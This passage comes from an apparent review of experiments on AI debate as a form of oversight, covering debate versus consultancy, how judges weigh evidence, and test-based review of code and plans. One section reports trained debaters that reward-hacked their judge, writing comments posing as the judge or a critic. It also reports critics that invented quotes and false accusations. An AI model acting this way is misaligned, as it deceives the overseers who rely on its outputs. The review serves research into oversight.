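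Besides debate and ordinary consultancy with one adviser, the researchers tried two new arrangements. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses an adviser for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both advisers side by side, but neither adviser sees what the other wrote. Accuracy was 68% with ordinary consultancy, 72% with ensembled consultancy, 75% with double consultancy, and 77% with debate.

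Seven of the nine points that separated debate from a single adviser therefore came from the judge seeing the case for both answers, and at most two came from the debaters' replies to each other. One-turn debates, in which nobody can reply, led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates. Similarly, GPT-4-Turbo, the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments, was most accurate after one or two rounds, and the DeepMind researchers found that the number of turns made little difference.

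| Study | Debaters | Judge | Debate | One adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained Llama 3 | Tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 77% | 68% | not tested |

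This matters for flaws that only the whole work shows, because the theory depends on replies: both the charge that the plan lacks an inspection and the step challenge rely on one side answering the other. The story experiments show that debaters can find and present good evidence, but they are a much weaker test of whether replies can narrow a large dispute to something a judge can check.

Small models may be bad at rebuttal, in which case better debaters would get more out of the extra turns. Debates between people provide slight evidence for this. Michael and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts in their debates, about 24 in all. In a quarter of them the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other, and in about a fifth the honest debater had not engaged with the opposing case. The study did not include a double consultancy with people, so the value of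 a skilled human reply is unknown.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the hidden-story design on longer texts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy for every type of judge in the study, but its debates were about disputed factual claims, on which judges may already hold opinions.

### How much of the story a question needs

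If one sentence settles a question, a debate about it reveals nothing about flaws that lie in the whole work. Pang and colleagues asked their unhurried readers how much of the text each question required. For hard questions, the ratings came out as follows:

| Context needed | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| A sentence or two | about 19% |
| A long paragraph or two | about 55% |
| A third of the text or more | about 26% |

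Agreement among the readers was only 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so their ratings give a rough impression of the collection but little information about any one question.

The debate researchers filtered their questions lightly. Michael and colleagues kept only those that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of the story. Khan and colleagues required an average rating of at least 1.5 for how much of the story a question needs. If the options are numbered 1 to 4, a question passes when half of its readers choose "a sentence or two" and the other half "a long paragraph or two". Neither group appears to have reported whether debate worked less well on questions that needed more of the story, the comparison that would bear most directly on the many-pointers objection.

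The hard label doesn't fill this gap. It marks questions that a person cannot answer in 45 seconds, perhaps only because the relevant line is hard to find, for example if it uses different words from the question. In a debate, the debaters do the searching, so such a question becomes easy for the judge once a debater quotes the line.

Pang and colleagues thought that the questions required reasoning over the full text. To test this, they had a program extract the 300 words most similar to the correct answer and pass them to a question-answering model. Even with this unfair help, the model reached only 78.3% accuracy, while people who read the text reached 93.5%. But the models of 2021 were poor readers, so part of the gap may be due to the model rather than the missing text. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of models that can take in long documents, reused some of the stories and found that extracting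 paragraphs was enough for most questions.

They therefore wrote questions that need the whole document, such as how many words the story has or who speaks the longest line. The answers depend on every page, but debaters could settle them with little effort. If one side names the wrong line as the longest, the other only has to quote a longer one, and a step challenge would settle the word count. These questions resemble the cost overrun in the construction plan and have little in common with an unwise strategy.

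About 40% of the fiction texts in the collection came from works much longer than 6,000 words, and Pang and colleagues kept only part of each. Questions about these texts therefore cannot test whether the whole plot holds together.

Khan and colleagues catalogued the judges' errors, which gives an indirect measure of how often quotes fall short. Human judges were wrong in 12% of debates. In 26% of those cases, the correct answer was hard to show with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text. So quotes didn't work well in at least 3% of all the debates, even though each question was about a short story and had one agreed answer. The most common cause, in 67% of the errors, was that the honest debater chose weak quotes when the story contained better ones.

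The design also makes the opponent's task easier because the question tells both debaters what the dispute is about. An opponent reviewing the construction plan, by contrast, has to think to ask whether steps 12 and 241 need the same crane.

### From short stories to books

Evidence on whole books is thinner and does not come from debates. Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative World Model*, tested ways to give a writer's assistant a memory of a long story. They wrote 176 questions about five serialised books of 50 chapters each. Every question needed evidence from at least two chapters, and they discarded any that could be answered from a single 360-word passage. Typical questions were who knew a secret and when they learned it, or whether a promised plot development ever happened.

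Claude Opus 4.8 answered every question from a small packet of evidence that a search system had collected. It scored 17.6% with passages from a conventional search and 89.8% with packets from the researchers' own system, which keeps a running record of who knows what and which plot threads are open. On 110 similar questions about public-domain books, the scores were 29.1% and 70.9%.

The same model read the evidence each time, so the difference came from which evidence it was given. This suggests that a small selection can settle many questions that span a book, which is encouraging for debate, where the opponent chooses the evidence. But the researchers work for PocketFM, the company that built the winning system. Conventional search also scored only 19.8% on 96 control questions that needed just one chapter, so having evidence spread across chapters was not its only problem. The packets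 included a model's notes on the chapters, which a judge in a debate would have to check against the text. Since the reading model never received a whole book, the results do not show how well current models read one or would find its flaws.

A debate about a flaw in a book could still look much like the one about the alien ship. Suppose that in chapter 31 of a long mystery novel, the housekeeper burns a bundle of letters to keep anyone from finding a second will. In chapter 38, she is astonished when a solicitor tells her that a second will exists. The opponent quotes both passages and says that the housekeeper could not have acted on something she did not yet know.

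The author replies with a line from chapter 12, in which she overhears the old man say that he has "changed everything". The opponent answers with a line from chapter 14, in which she tells the cook that he must have meant the sale of the orchard. If an earlier chapter had told her about the will, the author would have quoted it. The judge has now read four short passages from a book of perhaps 100,000 words, and only has to decide whether the remark in chapter 12 is enough to explain the fire in chapter 31. Software can confirm that all four quotes are genuine, but it cannot make that judgment.

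## Experiments: how well judges combine many pieces of evidence

The judge in the dispute over the housekeeper weighs four passages that each bear directly on what the housekeeper knew. The case against a building strategy may consist of twenty excerpts that each mean little alone. Even if all twenty are genuine, the judge still has to work out what they show together.

### What twenty weak signs are worth

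Suppose each excerpt favours the opponent by 1.3 to 1, meaning that excerpts like it are 1.3 times as common in plans with an unwise strategy as in plans with a sound one. A judge who starts at even odds should multiply the odds by 1.3 for each excerpt, provided the excerpts are independent. After twenty excerpts the odds are 1.3²⁰, or about 190 to 1, so the judge should be 99.5% sure that the strategy is unwise.

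Excerpts from one plan are rarely independent. If the client moved the opening date forward by two months, that one decision might explain a short drying time, a night shift, two trades working in the same room and a delivery with no reserve. Once the judge knows about one of these, the other three add almost no evidence. If the twenty excerpts fall into five groups like this, they give about as much evidence as five independent ones. The odds are then 3.7 to 1, and the judge should be only 79% sure.

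| Independent signs | Odds if each counts 1.1 to 1 | Odds if each counts 1.3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 20 | 6.7 to 1 | 190 to 1 |

A dishonest opponent can exploit this gap by presenting five signs as twenty, without using any false quote that the author could expose. The author can mislead in the other direction by falsely claiming that twenty separate signs have a single cause, which cuts the odds to 1.3 to 1.

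The opponent also chooses which excerpts to show. Suppose 26% of the steps look rushed in an unwise plan and 20% in a sound one, so a rushed step drawn at random again favors the unwise plan by 1.3 to 1. An unwise plan of 300 steps would have about 78 rushed steps, and a sound one about 60. The opponent could easily collect twenty from either, so the judge learns nothing from twenty hand-picked examples. Twenty steps drawn at random would be fair but weak evidence, with about five rushed steps from the unwise plan and four from the sound one.

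### How people combine evidence

People tend to be too cautious when combining independent pieces of evidence. Ward Edwards's *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968) describes an experiment with two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, returning each one before the next draw, and eight come out red. Most people estimate a 70% to 80% chance that this is the mostly red bag, but the correct answer is 97%.

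People can also overrate repeated evidence. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many participants treated reports that shared a source as if they were independent. A judge who does this and also underrates independent evidence might find an honest opponent with twenty independent signs about as convincing as a dishonest one with five signs repeated four times each.

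According to the story model of Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors arrange the evidence into a story with motives and causes, then choose the verdict that fits it best. They seem not to multiply odds at all. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), Pennington and Hastie gave mock jurors the same evidence from a murder trial in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% voted to convict. When the two sides swapped formats, 31% did.

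A judge who thinks in stories may assess the unwise strategy better than one who adds up scores, because a story can show how a tight schedule, a thin budget and an inexperienced subcontractor make one another worse. But the jury experiment suggests that telling the smoother story gives a debater an advantage regardless of the facts.

Studies of real trials are more reassuring about complexity. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases. The judges agreed with the juries in 78% of them, and disagreement was no more common in cases the judges thought hard to follow. However, this agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct. The judges and jurors had also heard all the evidence, while a debate judge hears only what the two sides select.

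Another line of research tests formulas that combine the evidence in place of a judge. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' overall judgments, mostly about health and behaviour, with a formula's predictions. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in at most 16% of the studies. Robyn Dawes found in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even formulas that weight every factor equally often beat experts, so a formula may help where nobody has the data to set precise weights.

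This suggests that, for the construction plan, the judge should rate each sign separately and combine the ratings with a fixed rule. That would keep a smooth story from swaying the total, but an opponent could still enter the same sign four times. In most of the research on formulas, nobody with a stake in the result chose the inputs.

### Fact checks in an invented world

An experiment from 2026 tested AI judges on 106 questions about three invented continents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions and page-long descriptions of the continents. The experimenter required each answer to combine several facts and involve some real uncertainty. One question asks whether a blockade strengthened or weakened an alliance compared with its rival. The correct answer is that it strengthened the alliance, which had to develop iron smelting and eventually made more iron than it had made bronze, while the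 rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer emphasizes the lost tin supply and the cost of switching to a poorer metal.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, read the description and argued for opposite answers in three statements each. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge could not read the description, but it could ask a third copy of the 70B model whether the description supported a particular claim. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

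| Fact checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

A few fact checks made both judges worse. Each figure in the first four rows comes from 318 debates, but the zero in the last row comes from 39. If the dishonest side's true chance of winning were still 5.3%, it would lose all 39 about one time in eight, so the recovery with twenty checks is uncertain.

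The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without fact checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge checked a claim by the honest debater that was true or nearly true, and the checker marked it false. For example, the honest debater claimed that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment and did not mention a dispute, but the checker returned "no" instead of "not addressed". In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then treated it as evidence for the dishonest answer.

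The experimenter thought the first cause was probably a design flaw and noted that the second was already uncommon with the larger judge, so the result may not reveal a real weakness in debate. The questions were also an easy test of combining evidence. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without checking anything, which suggests that the arguments alone usually revealed the answer. The experiment did not vary the number of facts per question, so it cannot show how many a judge can combine.

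People can also gain false confidence from checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, showed freelancers GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and had them research the answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. In an earlier experiment, a weaker model was right 75% of the time on its own, compared with 69% for people who could question it and 73% for people who could also see an argument for each answer.

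### Changing a judge's mind

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges weigh a debate against an opinion they already hold. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. Each participant chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

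The study's five experiments produced 507 human judgments. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who heard a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that about 92 people took part in the main experiment. With so few people, the final 57.6% is compatible with a true rate of 50%, so the evidence that debate changed wrong opinions is stronger than the evidence that it made people reliable.

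Combining several judges' verdicts improved accuracy more than letting the judges discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When groups discussed the debate after reading it, their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

AI judges gained little from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers first told the models to hold a true or false belief about the topic, some improved and others did not. The researchers think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as in the hidden-story experiments of Khan and colleagues. The AI judges probably knew most of the facts already.

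The experiment also showed that discussion can lead a panel away from the right answer. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone held the correct view gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong view adopted the correct one 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models, though in panels of three the reversal was not statistically significant.

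Each of these debates concerned one factual statement. Carro and colleagues describe the task as structurally simple, since only the unfamiliar content makes it hard. People can evidently use a short exchange to correct a mistaken belief, but the experiment did not test whether they can weigh twenty pieces of evidence against one another.

### Narrowing a dispute to one crux

If judges struggle to combine evidence, the debaters could do more of the combining first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI advisers look for their crux, the premise, inference or smaller question behind their disagreement. In each of up to five rounds, each adviser reads the other's argument, identifies the crux, updates its confidence, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge then reads the exchange.

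The experiment used 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two advisers had disagreed and one of them was right. The weak AI judges were 19.6% accurate alone, 49.2% with debate, 57.0% when they read the two advisers' separate arguments without replies, and 62.1% with disagreement resolution. Debate did no better than picking between the advisers at random, which would score 50% because one of them was always right.

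The judge did almost none of the combining in the new method, though. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge followed them in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. The stronger adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, slightly more often than the judge was at the end. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are mostly reliable and follow instructions, and they concede that their method is as vulnerable to a dishonest model as debate is. An author who wants a flawed plan accepted has no reason to adopt the opponent's view.

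Looking for a crux could still help in a debate between real adversaries. If the author and the opponent agree on everything except whether the subcontractor can hire more crews in August, the judge only has to settle that. But some disputes have no crux. Suppose both agree that the twenty signs are real and independent, but the opponent thinks each counts 1.3 to 1 and the author thinks each counts 1.1 to 1. They barely differ on any one sign, but multiplying the odds for all twenty gives the opponent 190 to 1 and the author 6.7 to 1.

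### Debaters who learn to exploit the judge

The debaters in these experiments followed instructions but had not been trained to beat their particular judge. A model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes and stop improving at the task, a problem called reward hacking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that AI judges of mathematics answers are easy to exploit in this way.

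*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model as judge. When the trained model faced the judge alone, its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to write comments posing as the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

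Training a critic at the same time prevented most of this. The author's best accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain is small. The more important benefit is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, so developers who could not measure accuracy would not have to guess when to stop.

The critic needed a word limit, however. In early tests without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Their limits of 50 to 150 words kept the judge reliable but left the critic little room to explain subtle errors. A critic with 150 words would have only seven or eight for each of twenty pieces of evidence, so the limit would rule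 out most cases built from many small pieces.

The researchers also tried a weaker judge that could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Its critic routinely invented quotes and falsely accused the author of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Software that verified quotes would catch the invented ones but not the false accusations. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate helps only if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Giving the author a rebuttal refocused the judge on the mathematics and raised the author's accuracy to nearly the level with the stronger judge.

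Kenton and colleagues separately trained only the critic, rewarding it using the known answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or that the judge was too resistant to changing them. So even in mathematics, a critic can detect that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the judge.

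Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same pressure without training a model. For each problem, the group generated 50 solutions and calculated what would happen if the author submitted whichever of several a weak judge liked best. On some programming problems, choosing from more solutions made the author win more often but be right less often. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, and selecting the critic's most persuasive critiques made little further difference. The group used only 28 questions. On formal mathematical proofs, an extra rebuttal lowered accuracy.

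Arcadia Alignment also noticed that a critic who could not think privately often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding the real one, by which time the judge was suspicious. An opponent who shows a judge twenty weak signs runs the same risk, because a few wrong ones can discredit the rest. If the signs are independent, losing one of the twenty should only reduce the odds from 190 to 1 to about 146 to 1.

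### Debating what the evidence adds up to

A debater can also mislead using only true claims. In the blockade question, the alliance did lose its tin supply, but the case for the wrong answer depended on making that loss seem decisive. Fact checks cannot catch this because the error is in the step from the evidence to the conclusion.

The proposed remedy is to let the debaters contest that step too, as Barnes and Christiano's rules already did. A debater who offers supporting claims must also assert that they are enough to establish the conclusion, and the opponent may attack this assertion instead of one of the claims. If they do, the next round is about the assertion.

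In the dispute over the building strategy, suppose the author accepts that all twenty excerpts are accurate but denies that they make the strategy unwise. The opponent then has to spell out the inference in claims that the author can attack:

- The twenty signs come from five separate causes.
- Signs of each kind are more common in plans that fail than in plans that succeed.
- Nothing else in the plan outweighs them.

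The author picks one. If the author says that the night shift and the late delivery both follow from the earlier opening date, the judge decides whether one decision explains both facts. If the author points to a reserve crew in step 204, the judge reads that step and decides whether the crew makes up for the tight schedule. Either question is much narrower than whether the strategy is wise. The exchange would also expose an opponent who had counted five signs as twenty, if the author knew which signs belonged together.

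The judge still has to make the last inference alone. Any argument that a set of facts supports a conclusion contains another inference that the other side could challenge, so the rules have to stop the challenges at some point. If the limit is six rounds, for example, the judge must decide without help whether the last few facts support the last small claim.

The debaters may also agree on five independent causes but still dispute whether each counts 1.1 to 1 or 1.3 to 1, a difference few judges could sense. Records of comparable projects would help, if they exist. Without them, the judge's small errors may all go in the same direction and multiply, as the author's rounding errors did in the running sums.

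Finally, the judge needs a starting probability. In the experiments that gave the judge two competing answers, one answer was right, so a judge with no other information could reasonably start at even odds. An engineer who reviews building plans has no such guarantee. If one plan in ten has an unwise strategy, five independent signs that each favor this flaw by 1.3 to 1 raise its probability in a given plan from 10% to only 29%. Twenty such signs would raise it to 95%. The debaters can also argue about the starting probability, but the evidence for it lies outside the plan, so neither can point to a passage that supports their estimate.

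## Experiments: failing tests, counterexamples and simulations as evidence

If the work under debate is a program, the judge can run it instead of working out from excerpts how its parts fit together. The opponent names an input and the output the program should give, and the judge runs the program and checks whether its output matches. Such a test may be three lines long and still use every module in a codebase of 10,000 functions.

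A failing test can also prove that a flaw exists before anyone has located it, so it works even against an obfuscated argument. If the conclusion is "this program works", one wrong output refutes it, even if nobody knows which function is faulty.

### Two modules and one crane

Suppose a building firm's software has one module that calculates the weight of a load and another that checks whether a crane may lift it. The first module returns the weight in kilograms. The second compares that number with the crane's limit, which the manufacturer gives in pounds. Neither module attaches a unit to its numbers.

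| Test | Input | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight module alone | 40 bags of 50 kg | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Crane module alone, limit 3,000 | 2,500 | allow | allow |
| Crane module alone, limit 3,000 | 3,500 | refuse | refuse |
| Both modules, limit 3,000 pounds | 40 bags of 50 kg | refuse | allow |

Forty bags of 50 kg weigh about 4,400 pounds, almost 50% more than the crane can lift. A reviewer who saw only one of the modules would approve it, because it passes its own tests. The opponent can expose the error by citing just the last row of the table, and the judge can check it knowing only that a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds.

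The opponent has to choose the input well, because only loads above 1,361 kg and up to 3,000 kg expose the fault. The program correctly allows lighter loads and refuses heavier ones. A judge who tried random loads of up to 10,000 kg would expose the fault about one time in six. If the firm's usual loads weigh less than a tonne, everyday use would never reveal it. An opponent who has read both modules can immediately pick a load that exposes the fault.

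Two pointers would also prove this fault, one to the line that returns kilograms and one to the line that expects pounds. The test is better when the weight passes through thirty other modules in between, because without the test the judge would have to follow the weight through all of them.

The author can still object that the program never has to handle such a load, that the expected output is wrong, or that the opponent ran an old version, but each objection raises a narrow question. If the two sides report different outputs and the judge lacks the resources to repeat the run, they can use the halving method that settles blockchain disputes to narrow the disagreement to one instruction.

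### Acting out a plan

A scheduling program can simulate the construction plan once somebody has turned its 300 steps into a table of tasks, durations, equipment and prerequisites. The simulator moves through the calendar and starts each task when its prerequisites are finished and its equipment is free. Steps 12 and 241 need the only crane in the same week, so the simulator postpones one of them, along with every task that depends on it.

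The opponent gives the judge the table and the date of the clash, and the judge reruns the simulation. The simulator checks every booking against every other, so it finds the conflict even if the opponent never suspected the crane. It also calculates the new finishing date, which the judge could not work out from the two steps alone.

Simulation can also expose risks that build up across a plan. Suppose five crews each have an 85% chance of being ready by 1 September, and work on the roof can't start until all five are. A reviewer of any one crew's schedule sees an acceptable risk. If the crews' delays are independent, the chance that all five are ready is 0.85⁵, or 44%. Simulating the plan thousands of times with random durations gives about the same figure.

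That figure assumes that the crews' delays are independent. If bad weather causes all the delays and holds up every crew at once, the chance is 85%. Whoever sets up the simulator can therefore move the answer from 85% to 44% without entering any false durations. The debaters can argue about whether the crews share causes of delay, which is a much narrower question than whether the schedule is sound, but the judge has to know about the assumption.

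The table can also be wrong. If its maker overlooks a step that hires a second crane, the simulator reports a conflict that does not exist. If nobody has entered the safety inspection as a requirement, the simulator will run a plan that omits it to the end without reporting a problem. Researchers have tried runnable evidence mostly on programs and puzzles, so the argument for using it on plans is mainly by analogy.

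### Judges who trace code by hand

The *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots at New York University in which five people with no programming experience judged which of two outputs a short function would return. Running the function would have settled each question, but the judges could not run code and had only a search engine and the arguments of AI models. They were right in 8 of 10 debates in each pilot, compared with all 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second.

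The researchers dropped the project but did not count it against debate, because the models were too bad at lying for the experiment to test anything. One model defended a wrong answer by calling a condition in the code abstract and metaphorical. According to the postmortem, a more skilled dishonest debater could invent a false but consistent account of how the programming language works, and a judge who cannot program might never notice. Letting the judge run the function would expose the false account at once.

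In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported a larger test with AI judges. The debaters proposed solutions to programming tasks and visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged which were correct. Each debater defended its own solution, so both could be right or both wrong. The researchers compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, which varied the task, the models, the number of proposed solutions, and whether debaters gave their first speech or the best of four. Debate did worse in 11, equally well in 4 and better in 1.

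In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the solutions did as well as or better than judges who also saw arguments. Debate did the most harm when both debaters were wrong. In those cases, on the programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini debaters, the judge gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

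Debate beat consultancy only on the puzzles, with a single proposed solution and the best of four speeches. Choosing among four speeches raised accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1% but lowered accuracy after consultancy from 78.0% to 75.0%. Better arguments may therefore help debate more than consultancy, as Khan and colleagues found with hidden stories, but on the easier programming tasks, choosing the best speech tended to favour consultancy.

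### When an objection helps

Three months later, Elasky and colleagues found a clearer pattern with stronger models and harder tasks. One model proposed a solution, a second copy critiqued it and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged. The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. The table shows how much better debate scored than consultancy on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often judges who reached the correct verdict had worked through the solution themselves rather than just summarising the debaters' arguments.

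| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

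The last two differences could be due to chance. In those two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. In the other three, the critic was better and the judge kept checking. A useful critic gave the judge something concrete to try, such as an input that would make the program fail or a puzzle grid that broke the proposed rule. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat these two conditions as a hypothesis.

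Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The gain was smaller when the judge was stronger. On the first pairing in the table, it fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 with a judge as large as the debaters, because that judge could already spot many of the errors alone. It fell to 7.3 when the original judge was given simpler instructions.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in the three pairings that benefited, where verdicts after the critic's opening statement matched those after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant made no significant difference in one of the two pairings tested and lowered the score by 5.6 points in the other. With the hidden stories, a second adviser had closed most of the gap, but that adviser argued for the opposite answer. Here each consultant defended its own solution, and neither criticized the other's.

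An exchange between reviewers may help more when someone uses it to revise the work. Qiu and Gill gave an AI agent 105 programming problems. It passed 77% alone, 77% after one independent review and 75% after two. When a reviewer and a critic argued until they agreed and the agent then revised its program, it passed 87%. The gain over working alone is only about ten problems, and the exchange improved the program without having to convince a judge.

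The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment had to trace inputs by hand, and they made mistakes. The researchers examined cases in which the proposer and critic both rightly accepted a solution but the judge rejected it after the full debate. In these cases, the judge had often invented its own counterexample and made an arithmetic error. Running the counterexample would have exposed the error, so these results probably understate how much a critic can help a judge that can run code.

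### Eighty agents and one test

AI reviewers can agree on a claim about a program that is far from how the program behaves, as a case from security research shows. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for defects in which some AI agents proposed flaws and others tried to refute them. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the agents reported a padding oracle in the module that handles encrypted messages. To exploit this type of flaw, an attacker who has intercepted a message sends the program many altered copies. If the program reacts differently when a decrypted copy happens to have the right format, the attacker learns a little each time and can eventually recover the secret.

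The campaign used more than 80 agents. Ten of them, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, reviewed this finding, and all ten confirmed it. Agarwal elsewhere says that all 80 or more endorsed it. Then an agent that had not seen the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing, and the vulnerability did not exist.

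Every agent had wrongly assumed that a correctly formatted result meant the program had recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered copy with the right format yields a wrong key, which then fails a later check. From outside, this failure looks the same as the one caused by a badly formatted copy. The mistake was about how two stages of the program work together, which the agents tried to work out by reasoning and the test showed by running them.

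Agents also unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library. They dismissed a number overflow because they thought only a file of at least 174 MB could trigger it. Another agent, told to look for a smaller trigger, found one of 4.8 KB, and the overflow is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. So a missing witness was weak evidence that the program was sound, as Marro and colleagues would predict.

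Running a test can also mislead. One test program for wolfSSL, another encryption library, appeared to confirm a leak but had measured its own calculations instead of the library's. Agarwal then required every test to measure the target's behaviour. This account comes from one person's work, the rules changed along the way, and no comparison isolates the effect of testing. The OpenSSL result does not depend on such a comparison, however, because anyone can rerun the three cases, which matters to maintainers who already struggle with many false reports.

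### Weak reviewers and strong coding agents

Coding agents now write software changes that a person or a cheaper model has to approve. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked when a weak reviewer can do this reliably. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in open-source Python projects and ran each project's official tests, which the agent had not seen. In total, 101 attempts failed, and 76 of those failures were omissions, meaning the change left out required behaviour.

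In one attempt, the agent had to make a database query in Django, a toolkit for building websites, reject any value other than true or false. It added a check that the value was one of the two, along with a test, and the change looked right. But Python treats 1 as equal to true, so the query still accepted 1. A single call with the value 1 demonstrates the bug. A reviewer who only reads the change has to know this quirk and think of it.

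Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of six reviewers, accepted all nine omissions in a preliminary set when it saw only the change. Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers organised but unchecked notes on the requirements and on what might be missing. With these notes, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective changes but wrongly rejected 62% of the good ones. With the official test results instead, it made no mistakes on the same 122 changes. Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures.

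This shows less about judgment than it seems to, because the official tests also defined which changes counted as defective, so a reviewer with the results needed only to read them correctly. Even so, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 47% of the good changes, and in the errors by smaller models that the researchers examined, the model wrote that the tests had failed while citing evidence that they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend that software act on a clear test result directly instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

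The official tests aren't available when a real change arrives, so the researchers also had a model write tests from the description of the problem. They kept a test only if it failed on the project before the change, which showed that it could detect the missing behaviour. They then combined these tests with automatic checks for code errors and sent the unresolved cases to Llama 3.1 8B. On 121 changes, the system caught 76% of the defective ones but also rejected 66% of the good ones.

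The automatic checks settled only 36 of the 121 cases. The weak reviewer judged the other 85 and caused 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. Rejecting a change because it failed a generated test was right 82% of the time, but about 74% of all the changes were defective, so rejecting every change would have been right nearly as often. Accepting a change because it passed a generated test was right only 30% of the time, hardly more often than accepting every change, which would have been right about 26% of the time.

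### Reviewers that read but seldom run

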